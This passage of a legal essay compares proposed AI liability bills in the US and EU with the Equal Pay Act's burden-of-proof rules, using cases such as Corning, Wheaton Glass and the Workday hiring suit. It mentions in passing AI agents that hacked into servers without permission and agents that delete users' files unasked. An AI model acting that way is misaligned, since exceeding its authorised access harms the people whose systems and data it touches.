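The broadest US federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. The bill covers almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The harms it lists include property damage, physical injury, financial loss, harm to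 reputation and emotional distress.

A claimant could win against a developer in four ways. The first two require proof that the developer was careless, either in the design or in the instructions and warnings. The third applies if the system did not match a specific promise the developer made about it. The fourth, strict liability, applies if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way, even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

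Strict liability under the bill may cover fewer cases than its wording suggests. To prove careless design, a claimant must generally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Strict liability requires a defective condition, but the bill gives no separate test for one. Courts would probably borrow a test from existing product law, and courts in many states also consider alternative designs. A customer whose files an AI agent deleted might therefore need an expert to describe a better agent for either kind of claim. The bill makes careless design claims somewhat easier by letting a court infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

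Developers are not strictly liable when the harm comes solely from a deployer's substantial modification of the system. The text does not state who must prove this. A deployer that makes such a modification or intentionally misuses the system becomes liable as if it were the developer.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) that a claimant may struggle to identify a defect "at the time of sale" in a system that keeps learning. It also warns that the bill would apply to harms that occurred before it was enacted, which raises questions of fairness. A developer can respond to a new law by making future products safer, but it cannot redesign a model it has already sold.

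Hawley's second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, responds to the hacking incidents of 2026. He announced it with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The standard of fault is less clear. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

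Hugging Face would have to prove what people at OpenAI knew if the bill requires recklessness, but not if it imposes a duty to set reasonable limits, which is a negligence rule. Under either description of the bill, a developer that had taken every sensible precaution would probably owe Hugging Face nothing.

US Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further. On 7 October 2026 she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act). In her news release, carried by Targeted News Service, she presents it as a way to hold developers accountable for harm that their agents cause. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue, and Stanciuc reports that reasonable care would not protect a developer. Of the three federal texts, this one would help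 Hugging Face the most. It is also the least advanced, since a discussion draft is open for comments and has not begun the legislative process.

Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Other federal drafts could affect what states can do. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. If Congress passed that draft, its negligence rule might displace stricter state laws such as New Jersey's, depending on how widely courts read the override. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, also relies on a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. However, that Act would let states give people greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*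 (2026).

### The European Parliament's two tiers

The European Parliament proposed liability without fault several years before these American bills. In October 2020 it adopted a resolution with a draft regulation on the operators of AI systems. The draft defines an operator as a business or person who either controls the risk of running a system and benefits from it, or continuously supplies its data and technical support. A hospital that uses a diagnostic system would be an operator, and the system's developer might be one too.

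The draft has two tiers. The operator of a system on an official list of high-risk AI is strictly liable for harm to life, health or property and for some serious non-physical harm that leads to economic loss. The operator cannot avoid liability by proving that it was diligent or that the system acted autonomously. Its only defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event beyond its control. A flood that destroyed the hospital's equipment might qualify, much as exceptional rain excused the owner of the artificial lakes. In return, the draft caps compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other harm, and requires operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance.

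For AI systems outside the high-risk tier, the draft presumes that the operator was at fault. The operator can rebut the presumption by proving either that somebody activated the system without the operator's knowledge, despite all reasonable measures to prevent it, or that the operator chose a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. Force majeure is a defence here too. This tier closely follows the procedure of the Equal Pay Act, because the defendant must prove a reason from a short list. However, the reasons mostly concern care, which is irrelevant under both the Equal Pay Act and the high-risk tier.

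The European Parliament cannot introduce such legislation itself, and the European Commission did not adopt its design. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have kept national fault rules but made fault easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Andrea Bertolini's 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended strict liability for high-risk systems. Bertolini would hold a single operator liable, so that victims would not have to work out which of several companies was to blame.

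### Bills that keep or restore a fault test

The Vermont General Assembly's *Liability standards for developers and deployers of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), or H.792, comes from the same family of drafts as the AI LEAD Act and shares many of its definitions, but does not provide for strict liability. A developer is liable "only if" the claimant proves that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Representative Priestley and seventeen colleagues introduced the bill. The Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026), or HB 712, is very similar. Delegate Grammer introduced it in February 2026.

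Under both the Vermont and Maryland bills, a court must presume that an AI system is not defective if its developer has tested it in line with industry practice, reduced the foreseeable risks and told customers about them. Vermont adds further conditions, including a data sheet that the state attorney general can request. The claimant may still rebut the presumption. Under the Equal Pay Act, the technician's proof of unequal pay for equal work creates a presumption against her employer, whereas under these bills the developer's records would create one in the developer's favour. The claimant would already have to prove carelessness.

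The two bills also share what looks like a drafting mistake. To establish a defective design, a claimant must prove, among other things, that the developer "accounted for" both intended and foreseeable unintended uses. The drafters presumably meant to require proof that the developer failed to account for them.

Maryland's bill, like the California provision that Hugging Face's supporters have invoked against OpenAI, does not let a company defend itself by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The ARCH Act includes the same idea. A ban on that defence is therefore compatible with either negligence or strict liability, and leaves open whether the claimant must show that the company did anything wrong.

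In Illinois, SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed on 4 February 2026, would move in the other direction. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), a frontier model developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for critical harms only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify for this protection by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Victims of the worst accidents would thus have to look for evidence that someone at the company knew of the danger, which is the evidence they are least likely to have. Publishing a protocol is useful, but it does not show that a company was careful.

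The RISE Act, a federal bill, offers a narrower immunity. Under the terms reproduced on Congress.wiki, it would protect a developer from civil liability when a professional uses its system to serve a client and the system makes an error. The developer must publish the system's known limitations and keep that information up to date, and it loses the immunity if it was reckless or wilful. This bill is better justified than Illinois's, because a doctor who has read about a model's weaknesses can check its work, while people harmed by a frontier model may never have dealt with it.

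### The proposals compared

The status column gives the latest recorded step for each text.

| Proposal | Who is liable | Harms | Standard | Defences or limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage | Strict liability | None listed | Model bill, July 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | Harm from defective frontier models | Product liability | Substantial alteration by someone else | Model bill |
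| New York A8833 | Developers of very costly models | Injuries to non-users | Strict liability if a human would have committed a wrong | Human standard of care met; capabilities failure | In Assembly committee, January 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot providers, including distributors | Injuries to users | Strict liability | Reasonable care is no defence | In Assembly committee, November 2026 |
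| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers that modify or misuse a system | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm; property damage | Negligence, broken promise or strict liability for defects | Substantial modification by a deployer, on the strict route | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking | Recklessness or negligence | Reasonable limits on hacking skills, if the standard is negligence | Introduced autumn 2026 |
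| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm by AI agents | Strict liability | Reasonable care is no defence | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| European Parliament resolution, high-risk tier | Operators | Death, injury, property damage and some economic loss | Strict liability | Force majeure | Adopted October 2020; never became law |
| Vermont H.792 | Developers; deployers that alter or misuse a system | Similar to the AI LEAD Act | Negligence | Presumption in favour of companies with documented precautions | Introduced 2026 |
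| Maryland HB 712 | Developers; deployers that alter or misuse a system | Similar to the AI LEAD Act | Negligence | Presumption in favour of companies with documented precautions | Introduced February 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Frontier developers | Critical harms | Intent or recklessness | Immunity depends on a published protocol and report | Referred to Senate committee, February 2026 |

### Which texts come nearest to the Equal Pay Act

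The high-risk tier of the European Parliament's draft and New York's A8833 come nearest to combining liability without fault with a closed list of defences. The European list is clearly closed, since the operator's only defence is force majeure. That defence differs from the four in the Equal Pay Act because it can explain an accident, such as one caused by a flood, without showing that anything about the AI system's behaviour was acceptable. Under the Equal Pay Act, a seniority system both explains why two technicians earn different salaries and makes the difference lawful.

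A8833's defences are more like the Equal Pay Act's, because they depend on whether what the system did has an innocent explanation. If an agent sells a client's shares just before the price rises, its developer could try to prove that a competent human broker would have sold them too. The developer's own diligence would not matter, just as the laboratory's salary audit did not.

However, the shareholder has more to prove at the start than the technician does, because he must show that the agent's conduct would have been wrongful in a human. If he has shown that a human broker would have been negligent, a developer that argues that the agent met the human standard of care is mostly denying his case, as a laboratory does when it argues that the two technicians do different jobs. The defence is more than a denial only if the law requires less of the shareholder at the start, for example only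 proof of the sale and his loss, and leaves the developer to prove that the sale was reasonable.

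## What the claimant must prove, and against whom

The Equal Pay Act requires the technician to prove less than New York's bill would require of the shareholder. To establish a prima facie case, she must prove that she and a male comparator work in the same establishment, that he earns more, and that their jobs require equal skill, effort and responsibility and are performed under similar working conditions. She does not have to prove what anyone at the laboratory was thinking. A law on AI harms would need a similar set of facts that a victim could prove from outside the company, and it would have to specify which company is liable.

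### The prima facie case

"Establishment" usually means one physical place of business. In *The Failure of Existing Employment Laws to Close the Gender Wage Gap*, Brake (2010) told a Senate committee that a claimant can compare herself with someone at another site only in unusual circumstances, such as when a central office controls hiring, salaries and staff assignments. If the laboratory had a second site whose manager set salaries independently, the technician could not compare herself with a man there. She would have a better chance if headquarters set pay for both sites.

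Equal work is harder to prove. The usual test comes from the Third Circuit's *Shultz v. Wheaton Glass Company* (1970), a case about a New Jersey bottle factory. Its "selector-packers" inspected bottles and packed the good ones in cartons. Men earned $2.355 an hour for this and women $2.14. The company argued that the men's job was different because they also did sixteen other tasks, such as stacking cartons and sweeping. By the company's own evidence, those tasks took about 18% of the men's time.

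But the factory also employed handymen, known as snap-up boys, who did much the same extra work for $2.16 an hour, only two cents more than the women earned. On those figures, the men's extra tasks would justify less than half a cent an hour, but the company paid them 21½ cents more than the women. The court ruled against the company, holding that jobs need only be "substantially equal", not identical, and that an employer cannot escape the Act by inventing a separate job classification for women.

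Courts now ask whether two jobs share a common core of tasks and, if so, whether any extra duties make them substantially different. In 2025 a Pennsylvania jury found for two women who taught English and had compared themselves with a male social studies teacher in the same school district. One of the women, Dawn Marinello, earned $62,651 in 2020–21, while the social studies teacher earned $112,863. The district paid him separately for coaching football. The jury awarded the women a total of $165,000, and the district appealed.

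In *Blackwell v. United States* (2026), the Federal Circuit rejected an equal pay claim because the claimant and her male colleague had different responsibilities and working conditions. Debra Blackwell, a manager at the federal border agency in Houston, was standing in for her supervisor when she learned that the colleague had earned about $45,000 in overtime in 2019. They had the same grade and office hours, and both supervised small teams. However, he also oversaw eighteen officers on task forces, and he earned his overtime on deployments to emergencies such as a hurricane. She sought pay for phone calls and emails in Houston. Because Blackwell had to prove every element of her claim, the judges did not need to consider skill or effort.

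A claimant who cannot prove equal work gets nothing under the Act, even if the gap in pay is much larger than the difference in work. In the Second Circuit's *Edelman v. NYU Langone* (2025), a rheumatologist lost to a hospital system that paid a male colleague more. He had more experience, and his annual production target was about 17% higher than hers (6,100 units of work against 5,200). The court did not have to ask whether his pay was higher by the same proportion.

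Proving similar work is often a claimant's biggest obstacle, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Developments In Equal Pay Litigation Book* (2025). Brake criticised courts for reading the requirement so strictly that it suits standardised jobs much better than senior ones. In one case, an insurance company's only female vice-president lost even though the company's salary programme ranked all its vice-presidents equally. Bornstein argues in *Equal Work* (2018) that such narrow comparisons also prevent the law from dealing with low pay in mostly female occupations.

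Courts disagree about how many comparators a claimant needs. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act, supported the Pennsylvania teachers on appeal. Its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2026) argues that one better-paid man is enough. The Ninth Circuit held in 1983 that a claimant must earn less than the average man doing equal work. Suppose five men do the technician's job and earn $60,000, $54,000, $54,000, $52,000 and $50,000. Their average is $54,000, the same as her salary, so she has a prima facie case under the EEOC's rule but not under the Ninth Circuit's.

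Law360's *3rd Circ. Must Reject EEOC's Flawed Equal Pay Theory* (2026) objects that the one-comparator rule ignores the men who earn less. The EEOC answers that an employer can use those men's pay in its defence, as evidence that something other than sex explains the gap. One better-paid man is weak evidence of discrimination, but under the EEOC's rule his higher pay only requires the employer to explain the gap.

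### Why the Act can leave out motive

The comparator's salary is a baseline because it shows what the laboratory is willing to pay for the work. The $6,000 gap therefore measures the technician's loss and is evidence that the laboratory treated her worse. By proving that the work is equal, she has already ruled out the most obvious innocent explanation, that the comparator does a harder job. The other innocent explanations, such as seniority, depend on the laboratory's pay practices, so it is reasonable to require the laboratory to prove them.

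Judges have sometimes considered motive despite the Act's strict liability. Even in Wheaton Glass, the court concluded that the separate classification was meant to keep women in a subordinate role, and it counted this in the claimant's favour. In 2009 the Federal Circuit went further and required claimants to prove that a pay gap was based on sex, either now or in the past.

In *Moore v. United States* (2023), the Federal Circuit stopped requiring claimants to prove that a pay gap is based on sex. Timothy Moore, a manager at the Securities and Exchange Commission, earned less than two women in the same job after he missed the deadline for a programme that raised salaries to reflect earlier experience. A lower court dismissed his claim, partly because he had not alleged that sex discrimination caused the gap. All twelve appeal judges who considered the point held that proving this would amount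 to proving intentional discrimination, which the Act does not require. Moore could continue his case, but the agency could still argue that the missed deadline was a factor other than sex.

Moore's pay gap came from a procedure that was open to everyone. The same reasoning should apply if the gap comes from software. Suppose the laboratory buys a program that recommends salaries, and the managers accept $60,000 for the man and $54,000 for the woman without looking further. The statute forbids the laboratory to pay her less for equal work, however it arrived at the figure, so she would prove the same facts as before.

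The laboratory would then have to find out what the program had relied on and prove that it was a permitted factor, such as length of service under a seniority system. If the vendor would not explain the recommendation, the laboratory would probably lose. It might argue that the recommendation was itself a factor other than sex, but whether that worked would depend on how broadly the court read the catch-all defence. A legislature could settle the point in advance. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

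### A baseline for AI decisions about people

When an AI system makes the same kind of decision about many people, the law can use one person's result as the baseline for another's. A woman whose bank charges her 9% interest might find that it charges a man 7% for the same kind of loan. The statute would have to define what makes two borrowers equal, as the Equal Pay Act does for jobs. It might list income, debts, repayment record and loan size.

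The legislature should write that list, not the bank. A model will normally give the same answer for two people if it has identical details about both. If the bank could insist that comparators match on every detail its model uses, almost nobody would find a better-treated comparator. For example, one hiring model gave lower scores to women with career breaks. If a woman could compare herself only with men who had taken similar breaks, her claim would fail because of the detail that put women at a disadvantage. Wheaton Glass tried something similar when it relied on a separate job classification for women.

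Applying the one-comparator rule to a large lender would also create the opposite problem. Among 100,000 borrowers, almost anyone could find someone of the opposite sex with similar finances and a slightly better rate, because no short list of factors captures every relevant difference. The rule may be tolerable in a laboratory with six technicians, but it would give nearly every borrower a prima facie case. Comparing the claimant with the average of closely matched borrowers would be fairer, and the bank could easily calculate that average from its records.

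An expert can also test software in a way that no employee could test a human manager, by submitting the same loan application twice and changing only the applicant's sex. If the interest rate changes, the bank will struggle to find an innocent explanation. But a model that never receives the applicant's sex will pass the test even if it relies on career breaks, so a pass should not defeat a claim.

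Rejected job applicants have a harder task than borrowers or employees, because they seldom know who else applied. Even Blackwell, who worked in the same office as her comparator, found out about his overtime only because she was doing her supervisor's job. A law for AI decisions would therefore have to give claimants access to anonymised records of similar cases, or the right to use a comparator would be of little use to them.

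### Injuries and intrusions

A customer whose files an AI agent has deleted cannot rely on a comparator, since the deletion would be just as wrongful if the agent had deleted everyone's files. The law could list such harms in advance and require the claimant to prove that the AI system caused one of them.

The listed harm would have to be nearly always wrongful. Unauthorised access is a good candidate, because access is judged against what the owner permitted. Hugging Face could prove from its own records that agents had entered its servers and that it had not allowed them in, without proving what anyone at OpenAI knew. The customer with the missing files would similarly have to prove that she had not agreed to the deletion. Financial loss in general is a poor candidate. If an agent finds a shop a cheaper supplier, the old supplier loses money, but nobody has done anything wrong.

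Mistaken advice and diagnoses are also difficult to list. A model that overlooks a tumour in a scan has not caused the cancer, so the patient has to compare her present condition with what it would have been after a correct reading. She also has to show that a correct reading could reasonably be expected, since even good radiologists miss some tumours. That would require a standard of competence much like the one in New York's A8833. A statute modelled on the Equal Pay Act would work better if it began with harms that need no such standard, including unauthorised access, destroyed data and injuries by AI-controlled machines.

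Causation matters much more for these harms than under the Act. Nobody disputes that the laboratory's payroll is the reason for the technician's low pay. But when a customer's files go missing, the cause may be an agent, a colleague or a failing disk. The customer would need logs that show which program issued the delete command, and the company that runs the agent probably holds them.

Even with good logs, the parties could still dispute causation, because tort law excuses a defendant whose contribution was too remote from the harm. Suppose the customer told the agent to "free up some space", or a chatbot told her which folders were safe to delete and she deleted them herself. In both cases the company could argue that the loss resulted from her own choice. Companies that cannot defend themselves by proving they were careful will have more reason to make such arguments. A legislature could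 limit these disputes by applying strict liability only to harm from a system's own actions, such as issuing the delete command, and leaving harmful advice to negligence law.

### Developer, deployer or user

Employers do not always set pay alone. The union at Wheaton Glass had insisted on the separate classification for women, but the government sued only the company. In Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under the Act could not recover a share of what it owed from the unions that had negotiated the unequal wages. An underpaid employee therefore has one clear defendant, the employer, which bears the whole cost.

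Responsibility for an AI harm can be harder to assign than responsibility for unequal pay. Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent built on another company's model. A client tells the agent to tidy up its accounts, and the agent deletes records that belong to the client's supplier. The supplier might sue the developer that trained the model, the bookkeeping firm that deployed the agent, or the client that used it.

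The developer could have trained the model to ask for confirmation before it deleted anything. The Future of Life Institute argues that only developers should be liable for catastrophic harm, because small deployers can do little to test or fix the underlying model and only the developer has access to the evidence about its design and training. A large developer can also pay more than a bookkeeping firm. But these arguments are weaker for ordinary harms. The developer may not know that the firm gave its agent access to a supplier's records, and some developers are start-ups whose customers are large banks.

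The deployer most resembles an employer. The bookkeeping firm chose to use an agent for this work, decided which files it could reach, and probably has a record of what it did. The supplier can also identify the firm more easily than the company behind its model. In lending and hiring, the deployer also holds data on other applicants, which claimants need to find a comparator. The main drawbacks of suing a deployer are that it may be small and may be unable to explain how the model behaves.

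Strict liability for users would add the least. If the client told the agent to destroy the supplier's records, the client should pay, but the law on intentional wrongs already covers that. If the client only asked the agent to tidy up, it had little control over what followed. Users are also often hard to trace, and many have little money.

Contracts can undo a legislature's choice of whom to hold liable. If the law makes the developer liable but a contract requires the bookkeeping firm to reimburse it, the firm pays. The supplier still receives compensation, but the developer has less reason to make its agents safer. The institute's bill voids such contracts altogether. That may go too far for ordinary harms, since a large bank that has retrained a model may know more about its risks than the developer does. A legislature could instead void them only where the deployer had no practical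 way to inspect or change the model.

Under the institute's bill, all the frontier developers behind a harmful model are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the full amount from any of them. The developer that pays can then recover shares from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. If a law extended this to deployers, the supplier could sue the bookkeeping firm for the full amount and leave it to recover the developer's share. The supplier would not have to wait while the two companies argued about responsibility.

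### The Workday case

One American court is already considering how far a developer is liable for decisions made with its software. Derek Mobley, whose 100 or so rejections came through Workday's screening platform, had applied to Workday's customers, not to Workday, and federal employment law mainly binds employers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a judge dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support treating Workday as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of its customers. The judge allowed him to amend it.

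Before ruling on the new complaint, the judge asked both sides whether Mobley had alleged that the tools took part in decisions or only that they automated criteria set by employers (U.S. District Court, *Notice of Questions*, 2024). In July 2024 the judge held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. According to the law firm Proskauer, the ruling relied on allegations that employers had delegated traditional hiring tasks to Workday's tools. The judge wrote that a distinction between human and software decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era" (quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*).

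Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, reports that the agency theory covers what Workday's own AI does but not screening on criteria that an employer chose. If a hospital tells the software to reject anyone without a nursing licence, the hospital must answer for that rule. If Workday's matching feature gives older nurses lower scores, Workday may have to answer too. This division seems sensible because each company is responsible for what it controls.

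However, the party that controls a system does not always hold the evidence a claimant needs. The court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the employers own the data and store them in accounts that Workday is not free to open. Applicants who sue the developer may therefore need information from hundreds of deployers to make a comparison.

The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. According to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday in June 2026. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject the applicants' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. The court will hear the applicants' request on 9 March 2027.

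According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it only supplies the software and made no hiring decisions. It also argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. Those claimants must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, which a rejected applicant can hardly know. A statute could make this much easier to prove by requiring deployers to record which AI features assessed each application and to give applicants that record on request.

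## Who carries the burden of proof

The applicants suing Workday have to prove how its software treated them, using records they do not hold. An underpaid employee has an easier task under the Equal Pay Act, because once she proves unequal pay for equal work, her employer must prove the reason for the difference. The employer loses if the evidence for that reason is missing or evenly balanced. An employer can usually find out why it pays someone a given wage, but a company that uses an AI system may be unable to explain why the system acted as it did.

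### The night inspectors at Corning

Until 1925, Corning Glass Works ran its plants in Corning, New York, and Wellsboro, Pennsylvania, only by day, and women did all the inspection. New automatic machinery then made a night shift worthwhile. Both states barred women from working at night, so the company moved men from other jobs to inspect at night. The women earned 20 to 30 cents an hour, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974). Most of the men came from the blowing room, where the lowest rate was 48 cents, and they demanded and got 53. There was some evidence that they also wanted compensation for doing "women's work". Other men who moved to the night shift got nothing extra.

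In 1944 a union contract gave all night-shift workers a supplement, at first five cents an hour. Corning paid it to the night inspectors on top of their higher base wage, and still did so when the Act took effect in 1964. The Secretary of Labor, who then enforced the Act, sued for the women's back pay.

Both sides accepted that a company may pay more for night work, but they disagreed about which part of the statute covered it, and so about who had the burden of proof. Corning argued that night inspectors had different "working conditions", so the Secretary had failed to prove equal work. The Secretary replied that the conditions were similar and that a night premium could only be a factor other than sex, which Corning had to prove.

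The Court agreed with the Secretary. Congress had borrowed the phrase "working conditions" from industry's job evaluation schemes, where it meant physical hazards and surroundings such as fumes. A Corning representative had explained this usage at the congressional hearings on the bill, and the company's own schemes had always rated the day and night jobs as equal.

The Act does not state who must prove the four exceptions, but the justices inferred from its structure and history that the employer must. They also noted that every lower court to consider the question had agreed, and that employers already had to prove any exemption they claimed under the older wage statute. Corning therefore had to prove that the higher base wage was "in fact intended to serve as compensation for night work". It failed to do so because the gap began when no other night workers earned a premium, and continued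 long after the company introduced a separate supplement for nights. By five votes to three, the Court concluded that the gap arose because men would not work for what Corning paid women. It was no defence that the company had paid only what the labour market required.

Corning's lawyer told the justices that an employer's "subjective intent" was irrelevant to whether working conditions were similar, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the argument. He was right about that, but the company's purpose mattered once it needed a defence. Under the Act, an employee doesn't have to prove what her employer intended, but the employer often has to prove it for its defence. A company could struggle to do so if its software made a decision that nobody there had thought about.

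The company also argued that it had corrected the pay gap. From June 1966 it let women apply for night inspection, and over the next two years they took 152 of the 278 openings. In 1969 it set one base wage for all new inspectors, but let existing staff keep a higher rate when they worked nights. The Court held that neither step was enough, because the women on days still earned less as a result of the original gap. A bank that corrected a biased lending model for new customers but left existing borrowers on their old rates would be in a similar position.

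### Exemptions in other statutes

Corning follows the convention, stated by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes in 1910, that whoever relies on an exception in a statute must prove it. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the convention to age discrimination. Knolls, a government contractor that designed naval nuclear reactors, had to cut about thirty jobs. Managers scored their staff for performance, flexibility and critical skills. The company then added points for years of service and used the totals to decide whom to lay off. Of the 31 people it chose, 30 were at least 40 years old.

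The age discrimination statute exempts decisions based on "reasonable factors other than age". An appeal court had ruled for the employer, Knolls, because the employees had not proved that its factors were unreasonable. The justices reversed, holding that Knolls had to convince the jury that the factors were reasonable. In the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, they conceded that this makes a case "harder and costlier to defend" than a duty merely to produce some evidence, and that it will sometimes change how employers run their businesses. They left it to Congress to decide whether the rule was worth those effects.

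The wording of an AI statute could therefore decide who bears the burden of proof, even if its drafters never considered the question. If the statute forbids an AI agent to delete a person's files and lists the exceptions in a separate clause, an American court will normally expect the company to prove that an exception applies. If it forbids only "unjustified" deletion, the claimant will probably have to prove that the deletion was unjustified. The AI LEAD Act leaves open who must prove that a deployer's modification was the sole cause of a harm, and a court that followed Meacham would probably put that burden on the developer. It would be safer to specify in the bill who bears it.

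Cunningham v. Cornell University (2025) concerned the written complaint, an earlier stage of a lawsuit. Cornell employees claimed that their retirement plans had bought record-keeping services in a way that the federal pensions statute prohibits. The statute has 21 exceptions to its prohibitions, and the Secretary of Labor can add more. Murphy (2025), in *Supreme Court refines pleading standard in ERISA cases*, reports that the justices ruled unanimously that employees' complaints don't have to explain why none of the exceptions applies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that it would be unfair to make employees dispute so many exceptions before they knew which one the defendant would use. Several of the exceptions also depended on facts that plan managers would be expected to have.

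Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but expected it to cause problems. Almost every retirement plan has to hire outside firms, and hiring one is a prohibited transaction unless an exception applies. An employee's lawsuit can therefore survive a motion to dismiss by alleging something that almost every plan does. Bloomberg Government's *Cornell Workers Score SCOTUS Revival of Retirement Plan Suit* reports that Alito encouraged trial judges to make employees respond in writing once the defendant had named its exception.

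An AI law could easily have the same problem. Agents routinely delete temporary files, usually because someone wants them to. If any deletion were enough for a prima facie case, a developer could be sued over these deletions and have to justify them. Requiring the claimant to prove that she had not agreed to the deletion would exclude most of those claims, and she is usually the one who knows what she agreed to.

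The law must also settle how convincing the defendant's proof has to be. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer only had to show that its workers were more likely than not exempt from overtime pay, which is the normal standard in American civil cases. An appeal court had required "clear and convincing" evidence. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, quoted by HR Dive, explained that a higher standard applies only if a statute or the Constitution requires it, or "in certain other rare cases". The Equal Pay Act is part of the same statute as the overtime rules, so the same standard almost certainly applies to its defences. If a judge thought there was a 60% chance that seniority explained the laboratory technician's lower pay, the laboratory would win, but it would probably lose if it needed clear and convincing evidence.

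A legislature could set the higher standard of proof for AI companies, but it would have to say so explicitly, and it would have little reason to. Explaining a model's behaviour is already hard under the normal standard, and hardly any company could meet the higher one, so the defences would be of little use.

### A reason that could explain the gap

An employer can have a plausible reason for a pay gap and still fail to prove its defence. Three women who investigated insurance fraud for the state of Maryland started on salaries of $43,495, $43,759 and $46,268. Four men in the same job had started on salaries between $45,298 and $49,842. Their employer, a state agency, placed each recruit on one of twenty steps within the job's grade on the state salary schedule. It argued that the men had better qualifications, such as a fraud examiner's certificate or earlier service with the state.

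Judge Keenan (2018), in *U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Maryland Insurance Administration*, accepted that the agency's reasons could explain the pay gap. But the Act requires an employer to prove that its reason "in fact explains" the difference. For three of the men, the agency had no evidence from the time they were hired that it had set their salaries for the reasons it now gave. For the fourth, an official had recommended a higher salary because of his experience, but nothing showed that the agency had acted on the recommendation. The women also had relevant experience. One had spent more than twenty years in the Baltimore police, about thirteen of them as an investigator. The court sent the case back so that a jury could decide whether the agency's reasons were the real ones.

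Judge Harvie Wilkinson dissented. He thought neutral factors easily explained the salaries, and he objected to a federal agency suing a state on such thin evidence. He wrote that Congress had provided four defences to stop courts from rearranging pay structures that had nothing to do with sex. His objection has some force for small gaps. Two of the men started only $1,803 above the lowest-paid woman, and few employers record why they offered one recruit slightly more than another, though the majority's rule gives them a reason to do so.

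Title VII is much easier on employers. Under the usual procedure, which the Supreme Court set out in McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green (1973), an employee who claims intentional discrimination first proves a few suspicious facts, for example that she was qualified for a job and the employer rejected her and kept looking. The employer must then give a legitimate reason, with some evidence to support it, but does not have to prove that this was the real reason. The employee has to prove that it was a pretext, and the burden of persuasion stays with her throughout.

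In *Leah Hollis v. Morgan State University*, Judge Harris (2025) applied the Equal Pay Act and Title VII to the same salary. The university had hired Hollis as an assistant professor at $60,000, less than it paid nine of the ten men she compared herself with. It explained that the men had published more and knew more about community colleges. However, it had called Hollis well qualified partly because of her experience at community colleges, and she had evidence that its written materials gave such experience no special value. Under the Equal Pay Act, the university must prove that its stated reasons were the real ones. Under Title VII, Hollis must prove that they were a cover for sex discrimination. She has unusually strong evidence of that, because a student swore that the head of Hollis's department had insulted Hollis and spoken of underpaying her to make her leave. A borrower who suspects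 a lending model of discrimination will never have such testimony about the model.

Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, who agreed with the result, urged the Supreme Court to clarify or abandon the McDonnell Douglas procedure. He wrote that judges had invented it and that it was more complicated than anything in Title VII's text.

Seyfarth Shaw reads the Hollis decision as also holding that a salary schedule is not a defence if the employer has discretion in applying it. The same should be true of software. If a bank's staff can override its lending model, or choose which details to enter, the bank would have to account for those choices as well as the model.

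### When nobody knows the reason

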